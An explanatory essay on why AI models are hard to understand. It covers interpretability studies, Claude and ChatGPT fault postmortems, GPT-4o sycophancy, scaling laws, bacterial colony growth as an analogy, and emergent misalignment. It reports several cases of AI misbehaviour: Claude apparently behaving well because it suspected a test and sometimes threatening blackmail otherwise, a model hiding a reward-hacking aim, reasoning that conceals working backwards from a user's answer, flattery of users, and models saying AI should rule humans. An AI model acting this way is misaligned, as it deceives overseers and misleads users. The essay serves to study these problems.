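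In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and the means to blackmail an executive. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged, which nobody could have learned from its answers alone.

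Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. But the researchers already knew the hidden aim, so they could choose which words to look for. They could not do this for an unknown problem, and none of these results shows what share of problems the lens would miss. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their own method was very likely to miss important safety-related computations. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had shown that it could find some problems this way, but this is still well short of reliably finding most of them.

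A tool could also meet Amodei's goal without making a model understandable. An engineer who sees the word "manipulation" has reason to look more closely, but still doesn't know how the model produced those particular false values. Doctors can likewise detect an illness reliably before anyone knows how it arises.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations were better at recognising harmful requests. At the end of the year, Nanda and his colleagues announced that complete reverse engineering would no longer be their main aim. They would instead work on specific safety problems, using the simplest method that helps and judging it by whether it solves the problem. This was partly a decision about priorities, so it does not prove that a full explanation is impossible,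 but one of the field's leading groups made it after years of trying.

### Why not ask the model?

Asking a model why it gave an answer would be much easier than studying its inner workings, but it doesn't work well, as the addition example shows. Claude learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe how they add, and training separately adjusted its parameters until it got sums right. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the calculation.

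A language model can also draw on published texts to produce a convincing technical description. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit in GPT-2 small. The answer names the main groups of heads but credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of his co-authors worked at Redwood Research. It also claims that the S-inhibition heads lower the score of the wrong name, whereas Wang and his colleagues found that these heads redirect the attention of other heads. GPT-5 could draw on a published analysis of GPT-2, but no such analysis exists for most of GPT-5's own behaviour.

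Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is more likely to explain the answer than an account given afterward. The model reads its own earlier tokens when it calculates the next ones, so the written steps can be part of how it reaches the result. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph of its computation showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written.

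In another case, Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said the answer should be 4. The graph showed that Claude divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. A reader who saw only the text would have seen an ordinary calculation and missed that the model had worked backwards from the user's suggestion.

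These are single cases, but broader tests had similar results. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time. But other tests that year found that when a problem was too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the text usually showed much more about how it reached the answer. People who monitor models for complicated misbehaviour therefore have good reason to read the reasoning, although harmless-looking text does not prove that nothing else influenced the answer.

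In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's activations and its text. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, a sign that the model's activations marked the conflict with its preference, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the researchers' option. When they began its reply with a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3 percent of the time.

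### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Looking inside a system can also mislead, even when researchers record everything and repeat their experiments carefully. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, tested this by applying standard methods of brain research to a machine that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple computers. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, so the pair could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record each one. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

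Researchers took a chip that ran several video games and disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain injuries. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors. But a transistor is a simple switch, and Donkey Kong happened to need an operation that depended on those transistors, while the other games did not.

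Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function was not to represent brightness. A statistical analysis of all the recordings identified the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but the researchers recognised them because they already knew the chip had them.

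Their methods missed the organisation that a textbook would start with. Transistors form logic gates, the gates form units that store and add numbers, and these units fetch a program's instructions and carry them out one after another. The chip could be understood, since engineers had designed it. The experiments produced real effects but did not reveal the level of description at which the chip makes sense.

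Researchers who study language models can run more specific tests than disabling a transistor, which shows only that something depends on it. When they replaced Claude's Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento, which is evidence about what those features represent. But Jonas and Kording could recognise a misleading result because they could compare it with the chip's design, and nobody has a design for the mechanisms that training produced in Claude.

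## Faults and odd habits traced in released AI products

Companies that sell language models have to correct faults in them whether or not anyone understands the circuits inside the models. A chatbot also depends on a lot of ordinary software, which directs requests to servers, picks tokens from the model's probabilities and adds written instructions to the user's message. Some faults come from that software and others from the model's training.

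### Three bugs in the software around Claude

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

The first bug began on August 5, when Anthropic's routing software mistakenly sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first, this affected 0.8 percent of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how work was spread among servers unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16 percent of requests were misrouted. A user who had reached a wrong server usually stayed on it for follow-up questions, so some people had constant trouble while others noticed nothing. Engineers fixed the routing rules and began releasing the fix on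 September 4.

Engineers caused the second bug on August 25 by installing a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

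The third bug affected the choice of the next token. Before drawing a token at random, the software narrows the list to the most probable ones. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 percent and "Lyon" 4 percent. If the software drops "Paris" from the list, it has to draw from much less probable tokens, even though the forward pass was correct.

Anthropic's engineers had seen a similar fault in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero, and they had added code to work around it. They later traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. The most probable token could then differ between operations run at different precisions.

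In late August 2025 the engineers corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. They isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but not on TPUs, and sent this to the engineers who had developed the method. They also undid the August change, first for Claude Haiku 3.5 and later for Claude Opus 3, and switched to an exact method. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

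The model's opacity made these bugs harder to notice, but not harder to explain. Although there is a right answer about which tokens are most probable, a reply to a user has no single right wording, so the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Once the engineers found the faulty code, they could say what it was supposed to do, show that it did something else, and fix it.

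### A sentence that made Claude worse at coding

In April 2026 Anthropic explained another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Two of the three causes given in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* were again ordinary. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, and had made a mistake in code meant to reduce computation. That code should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive.

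The third cause was a plain-English instruction for Claude to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and the engineers took the instruction out. Anthropic concluded that it had harmed Claude's coding in combination with other changes to the prompt.

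Removing one line and nothing else gives good evidence of what that line does, but it does not show how a limit on message length made the code worse. The engineers could read the instruction, but they had no comparable account of how the model applied it.

### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

Engineers cannot remove a habit that a model picks up in training by deleting a line of code. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit through several models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. Staff began to count its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The creatures usually appeared in metaphors, and the increases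 did not seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI staff looked at which answers mentioned goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, had a written instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had merely picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

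The instruction explained part of the habit, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was strengthening it. OpenAI's staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to examine outputs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals. They compared the scores of outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

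Each comparison was between answers to the same task, so the result can't be due to creatures appearing mainly in tasks that earn high scores anyway. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and that playfulness may have earned the higher score. A sharper test would be to replace "goblin" with "fault" in an answer and score both versions, but OpenAI does not report doing this. Mentions of goblins could become more common in either case, because training makes all the words of a high-scoring answer more likely, including incidental ones. OpenAI did not explain why answers mentioning these creatures scored higher.

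The company had applied this reward only to answers with the Nerdy instruction, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other answers. Staff therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instruction. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled with the instruction, they nearly tripled without it, from a lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers with the instruction to answers without it.

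An ordinary program could have kept the two apart:

```
if personality == "nerdy":
    add_creature_metaphor()
```

The second line runs only when the user has chosen Nerdy. A language model doesn't separate personalities this way. It uses the same parameters for all of them, so an adjustment that raises the score of Nerdy answers can also change the answers it gives with other personalities. In fine-tuning experiments, training on narrow tasks has changed models' behaviour much more broadly than this.

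OpenAI also suspected a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's own outputs as examples for later training, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. If a reward makes mentions of goblins more common in the outputs, some end up in the examples, and training on those makes them more common still. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be habitual, while most mentions of frogs were relevant. The search confirmed that there was material for such a loop, but OpenAI did not estimate how much the loop contributed.

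In mid-March 2026 the company retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did.

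Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so engineers added a written instruction against it. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was in files OpenAI had made public. According to Willison (2026), the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and also bans all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question.

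For users who liked the goblins, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from Codex's instructions. The ban on goblins is easy to remove because it is text, whereas the habit is spread through the model's parameters in a way nobody has described. Researchers can sometimes suppress a feature inside a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with a "rabbit" feature in Claude, but OpenAI does not report trying this. Its investigators compared outputs, rewards and training data, and did not report a faulty line of code or a set of parameters responsible for the goblins.

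### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious fault. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

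OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday, changed the model's written instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer account that followed on May 2. It reminded him of a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

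That longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. They included better use of feedback and memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

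Training can favour flattery even if nobody asks for it and each training signal is a sensible measure of something. As an invented example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. Weighting the two signals equally puts the flattering answer ahead, at 0.75 to 0.65, so training favours it.

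OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. Employees were more definite, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that several teams had examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

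The two reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and also learned that the model OpenAI restored, which dated from late March, was too flattering as well. OpenAI had described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. If the March model already flattered people, the changes new in April can explain only why the flattery got worse.

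The results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the update and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back daily. A test that counts approval favours a flattering model for the same reason that a reward based on approval does, so the A/B test was unlikely to expose this fault.

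Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the flattery. The company released the update anyway because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. People could see the signs in ordinary conversation, without looking inside the network.

Engineers restored the March version by replacing the whole set of parameters with an older one, which took about 24 hours. They could do this without knowing which change had caused the trouble. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small improvements might be possible, but that removing the tendency altogether would require more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

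### Explaining a fault by its training history

The goblin and flattery cases show that people can explain a model's behaviour without finding a mechanism inside it, by pointing to something in its training that made the behaviour more likely. Developers can use such an explanation to decide what to change before they train the next model. It also separates what people intended from what they got. OpenAI rewarded playful answers deliberately, and the goblins were an unintended result.

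Such an explanation does not show how the finished model produces the behaviour. Someone who knows that a reward favoured goblins still does not know which features make GPT-5.5 write "goblin" in one sentence and not in the next, or which parameters to adjust to stop it. OpenAI knew the probable cause by the time employees were testing GPT-5.5, but still had to rely on a written request. By contrast, the engineers investigating Anthropic's compiler bug used the history of the code to find the faulty operation, and could then replace it.

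The evidence for tracing a habit to training is also weaker than the evidence for the compiler bug. The best test of the goblin explanation would be to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, give only one the Nerdy reward, and count how often each mentions creatures. Repeating this with different random seeds would show how much the counts vary by chance. OpenAI reports no such experiment for the goblins or for GPT-4o. Anthropic's engineers could delete a sentence from a prompt and rerun their tests, but a developer has to repeat part of the training to remove a reward.

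A company that mainly wants to remove a fault may not need to know its exact cause, and the quickest remedy can make the cause harder to find. OpenAI both removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the training examples, so if later models stop mentioning goblins, that alone will not show which measure worked. Restoring the older GPT-4o likewise undid all the April changes at once.

The companies in these cases also investigated themselves and chose what to publish. A habit that OpenAI traced to its source makes a better article than one its staff gave up on, so published cases probably make tracing look easier than it is. In all four cases, the company had an interest in protecting its product's reputation. OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o did not mention that the restored model had the same fault, which became clear from Altman's remark and the reporters' work.

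Outsiders can check some symptoms of these faults. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted towards editing code before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although it does not confirm all her claims. Nobody outside OpenAI could do a similar audit of the Nerdy reward, because the company has not released the training outputs and their scores.

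Even investigators with unusual access may not be able to examine training. In August 2026, staff of the testing organisation METR and of Redwood Research investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They judged the agents' motives from the agents' messages and written reasoning. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

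METR has also called for deeper independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

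## Bacterial colonies, plants and the comparison with growth

People who build language models often describe training as growing something. Amodei wrote that developers set the conditions of growth, but that "the exact structure which emerges is unpredictable and difficult to understand or explain". OpenAI's staff explained the goblins by pointing to what they had rewarded in training, as a gardener might explain a leaning plant by pointing to the window.

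His footnote explains the comparison. Water, sunlight, a trellis and the choice of species determine roughly where a plant grows but not its exact shape. The corresponding conditions for an AI system are the architecture, data and training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model form without anyone designing them.

Bacterial colonies, Amodei's other example, allow a more exact test of the comparison than plants do, because biologists can grow many colonies in similar dishes and change one condition at a time. If the comparison is sound, the conditions should determine the general kind of colony that grows but not its details, and the same should be true of networks.

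### What decides the shape of a colony

To grow a colony, a researcher puts a drop of bacteria on a jelly made with agar and a nutrient, often a protein extract called peptone. More agar makes the jelly firmer, so cells move less easily. More nutrient lets them divide faster.

In *Bacterial Fractal Growth in the Concentration Field of Nutrient*, Fujikawa and Matsushita (1991) grew the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* on agar with very little peptone. The colonies spread in irregular branches with a fractal dimension of about 1.73, a measure of how fully a pattern fills space. Doubling the radius of a solid disc quadruples its area. When one of these colonies doubles in radius, the area its branches cover grows by a factor of only about 3.3 (2 to the power 1.73), because the gaps between the branches grow as well.

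The branches form because cells compete for food. Nutrient diffuses slowly through the agar towards the colony, and cells at the edge use it up as it arrives. If a small bump forms on the edge, its cells reach slightly more nutrient and divide faster, so the bump grows into a branch. The cells beside it then get even less food and divide more slowly. Fujikawa and Matsushita found that branches grew mainly towards higher nutrient concentrations, and that neighbouring branched colonies grew away from each other, as this account predicts.

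A computer model called diffusion-limited aggregation produces similar branching shapes without any biology. Particles wander at random and stick to a cluster where they first touch it. The tips catch most of the particles, so the cluster grows into branches.

By varying both nutrient and agar, Matsushita and others found five classes of pattern in *B. subtilis*:

| Agar | Nutrient | Pattern | How the colony spreads |
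|---|---|---|---|
| hard | low | thin, irregular branches | cells divide but cannot move across the surface |
| hard | high | compact, with a rough edge | cells divide but cannot move across the surface |
| medium | high | concentric rings | cells alternate between moving and staying put |
| soft | low | many dense branches | cells move |
| soft | high | an even disc | cells move |

Golding, Kozlovsky and colleagues report in *Studies of Bacterial Branching Growth using Reaction-Diffusion Models for Colonial Development* that the thin branches take about a month to grow and the even disc takes half a day. *Modelling of spatio-temporal patterns in bacterial colonies* describes equations that reproduce the different patterns when only the two concentrations change. *Universality in Bacterial Colonies* (2011) also treats these concentrations as the main influences on the pattern.

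The relation between conditions and pattern isn't always simple, though. Golding and colleagues also describe experiments by Eshel Ben-Jacob's group with another species, *Paenibacillus dendritiformis*. On agar of about 1.5 percent, its colonies were compact above 10 grams of peptone per litre and formed wide fingers at 5 to 10 grams. With less peptone, they became bushy and then increasingly ragged. This trend reversed below about 0.25 grams, on slightly harder agar, where the colonies became orderly again, with fine branches that radiated from the centre and ended along a clear outline. Below 0.1 grams, they lost this order.

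It is less clear how much the organism matters. *Self-Elongation with Sequential Folding of a Filament of Bacterial Cells* (2015) states that the large-scale pattern depends only on agar and nutrient, not on the organism's biological details. In support, *Self-similar colony morphogenesis by gram-negative rods* (Matsuyama and Matsushita, 1992) reports that several other species form fractal colonies with similar dimensions.

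But the two species above differ in how well they move on hard agar, so the same dish can produce different patterns. Colonies also differ within a species. *Machine learning identification of Pseudomonas aeruginosa strains from colony image data* describes colonies of 69 strains grown under common laboratory conditions. Each strain had a repeatable appearance, and a neural network identified the strain from new pictures with 90.7 percent accuracy. Amodei was therefore right to include species among the conditions.

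### Predicting one colony

Researchers can predict much about a colony without tracking individual cells. Luo, Wang and colleagues calculated which branch width and spacing would let a colony grow most (*Collective colony growth is optimized by branching pattern formation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, 2021). Thin branches were best when food was scarce or spreading was difficult, because a colony then feeds mainly at its edges, and thin branches have a lot of edge for their area.

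Luo and colleagues tested this with ordinary bacteria, which form branches, and with mutants that spread evenly. On agar with 4 grams of nutrient per litre, the branching colonies grew more efficiently. With 8 grams, or on softer agar, the mutants did better. The team then used the relation between conditions and branches to build a simple model, which correctly predicted colony patterns under more complicated conditions.

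Such a model still cannot predict exactly where each branch will go. Lu, Tsoi and colleagues (2022) simulated colonies with a similar model in *Distributed information encoding and decoding using self-organized spatial patterns*. They placed the first cells of each colony in one of 15 arrangements and added small random disturbances. Branching amplified the disturbances, so colonies from the same arrangement looked alike overall but differed in detail. A neural network trained on 800 examples of each arrangement could identify the arrangement from a new colony more than 93 percent of the time. With 10 examples of each, its accuracy was below 20 percent, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing.

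Real colonies also differ under the same conditions. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) filmed 81 colonies of a gut bacterium at various temperatures, humidities and agar concentrations for *Population-Scale Advancing Interface Modeling Reveals How Bacterial Swarms Encode Future Spatial Architecture*. Two colonies grown in the same conditions were hardly more alike in how they expanded than two grown in different ones. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because Duan and colleagues only used conditions in which the bacteria swarm and did not try to produce every class of pattern.

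The shape of a colony's own edge was a much better guide to its future. A trained model used the first 80 percent of a film to predict the colony's shape in the rest, and the predicted and real areas overlapped by 95 percent, though much of the final shape already existed by then. When the model saw only the first half, the overlap was 88 percent. Before the halfway point, the colonies looked too similar to predict much from their edges about which way each would develop.

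Biologists can also change how a colony grows by changing its genes. In *Engineered E. coli swarming for binary and analog input recording*, Shaw, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave *Escherichia coli* extra copies of single genes that a chemical switches on, so that the shape of a colony records how much of the chemical was present. Activating one gene made the colony cover the whole dish, and a computer detected without error from images whether the chemical had been present. For two other genes, the computer identified which of five concentrations had been present with 94 and 78 percent accuracy.

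The researchers chose genes whose roles in movement were already known, but had to run experiments to find out how those genes affected the pattern. One of them, *fliA*, helps cells build the flagella they swim with, yet strongly activating it made colonies smaller. A fourth gene did not change the pattern.

### Predicting the average error of a network

Developers can predict one property of a network quite accurately before training it. The loss falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Researchers call the formulas for this scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

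loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the part of the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because more than one word could usually come next in what people write.

DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about as much computation to train, it gives 1.94. At the lower loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 14.4 percent instead of 13.6. The team trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the published results and got noticeably different constants, so its exact numbers are uncertain.

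Scaling laws can give useful predictions for models much larger than those used to fit them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A prediction like this resembles a forecast of how fast a bacterial colony will grow. The predicted loss is an average over a large body of text, in this case computer code, and does not show what the model will be able to do.

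The same report gives an example of an ability that departed from a trend. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it had paid off. Earlier models had become worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 was very good at it. Extending the trend would have given the wrong answer, as it would have for the colonies that became orderly again when food was scarcest.

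### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases, including simple arithmetic, in which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. It called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Chris Olah had already pointed to a jump in arithmetic at about 10 billion parameters in a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He suggested that a new method inside the model might be replacing an old one.

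Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and the digits are independent, its score is p⁵:

| Chance per digit | Chance of a fully right answer |
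|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model's accuracy on individual digits improves steadily, but its accuracy on whole answers stays almost flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. By choosing a harsh enough scoring method, they made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly too.

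This weakens the case that something sudden happens inside the models, but it doesn't make their abilities easy to forecast. A person who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so the flat and then steep curve describes what users experience. To predict that curve, a developer has to know in advance which smooth quantity to measure and how it relates to success. This is easy for sums but much harder for tasks such as finding a fault in a contract. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and others found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the probability the model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one.

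Chance in training can produce jumps too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of small transformers on artificial tasks, changing only the random seed. At some sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, and the share that succeeded changed gradually with size. Suppose 20 percent of copies succeed at one size and 80 percent at the next. Someone who trains one copy of each size has a 64 percent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. Because training a large commercial model is expensive, developers rarely repeat it with other seeds to check whether a jump was due to chance.

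### Equal scores, different behaviour

Random seeds can affect a model's behaviour even when the standard test shows little difference. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On the standard test, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

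The researchers then tested whether the copies could recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Their accuracy on such sentences ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The training examples had rarely required the models to distinguish who did what to whom, so a copy could ignore this and still do well on the standard test.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and about 40 colleagues, mostly at Google, reported the same problem in many kinds of system. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their results varied much more on photographs that were pixelated or had altered contrast. Copies of a system that detects eye disease also scored alike until the researchers tested them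 on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers concluded that the training data and the usual test often don't determine which of many possible networks a developer gets.

Other results show more regularity. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Most runs developed in very similar ways, with a few outliers. Olah wrote in his note that the same features and circuits form repeatedly in different image networks, and compared this to dolphins and bats, which evolved echolocation independently. So some details of a network are not accidental. Developers' settings can also influence which of several methods a network learns, as with the clock and the pizza.

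Bacterial colonies grown under the same conditions vary in a similar way, but it rarely matters whether a branch points north or east. But if one copy of a medical system fails with a certain camera, patients may be harmed. A developer can test for the failures someone has thought of, but the copies may also differ in ways that no test covers.

### Training on insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, reports a striking and unforeseen result. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole. The answers do not mention the hole, and the examples are only about code.

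The resulting model usually wrote insecure code, as intended. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for and what it thought about humans and AI. About 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and in some it said that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers chose those eight questions because they produced striking results. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent.

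Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to change it. The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and that model stayed normal too. The effect of the insecure code therefore depended on whether the user had asked for it.

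Hardly anyone seems to have expected this. Owain Evans, who led the research, reported that before publication the group showed other researchers a list of possible results, and that those researchers found the real one very surprising.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper from OpenAI, partly explained this. The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. The feature that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, in quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model give fewer. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

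This suggests that GPT-4o had already learned from its training text to imitate such characters, and that the insecure code made it do so more often. In experiments with bad medical advice, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) also asked why the change spreads beyond one subject. To train a model to give bad advice only on medicine, they had to penalise changes in its other answers. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the general bad behaviour came back. By their measurements, a given change in the parameters lowered the loss more if it made the model harmful in general than if it made the model harmful only on medicine.

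Amodei's comparison fits the first half of this story well. The researchers chose the model, the data and the training method, but the effect on unrelated answers still surprised people. Within a few months, however, researchers had found a feature that controls much of the effect and an easy way to reverse it. The result was much harder to predict than to explain afterwards, although nobody has yet described all the steps that lead from the feature to a particular hostile sentence.

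### Where the comparison fails

Researchers can read every parameter of a network, make perfect copies and change a single number in one of them. Biologists never have this kind of access. They cannot copy a colony cell by cell and then move one cell to see what happens. Quanta Magazine compares researchers' access to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Olah named access to all the weights as one of many advantages that studying networks has over neuroscience.

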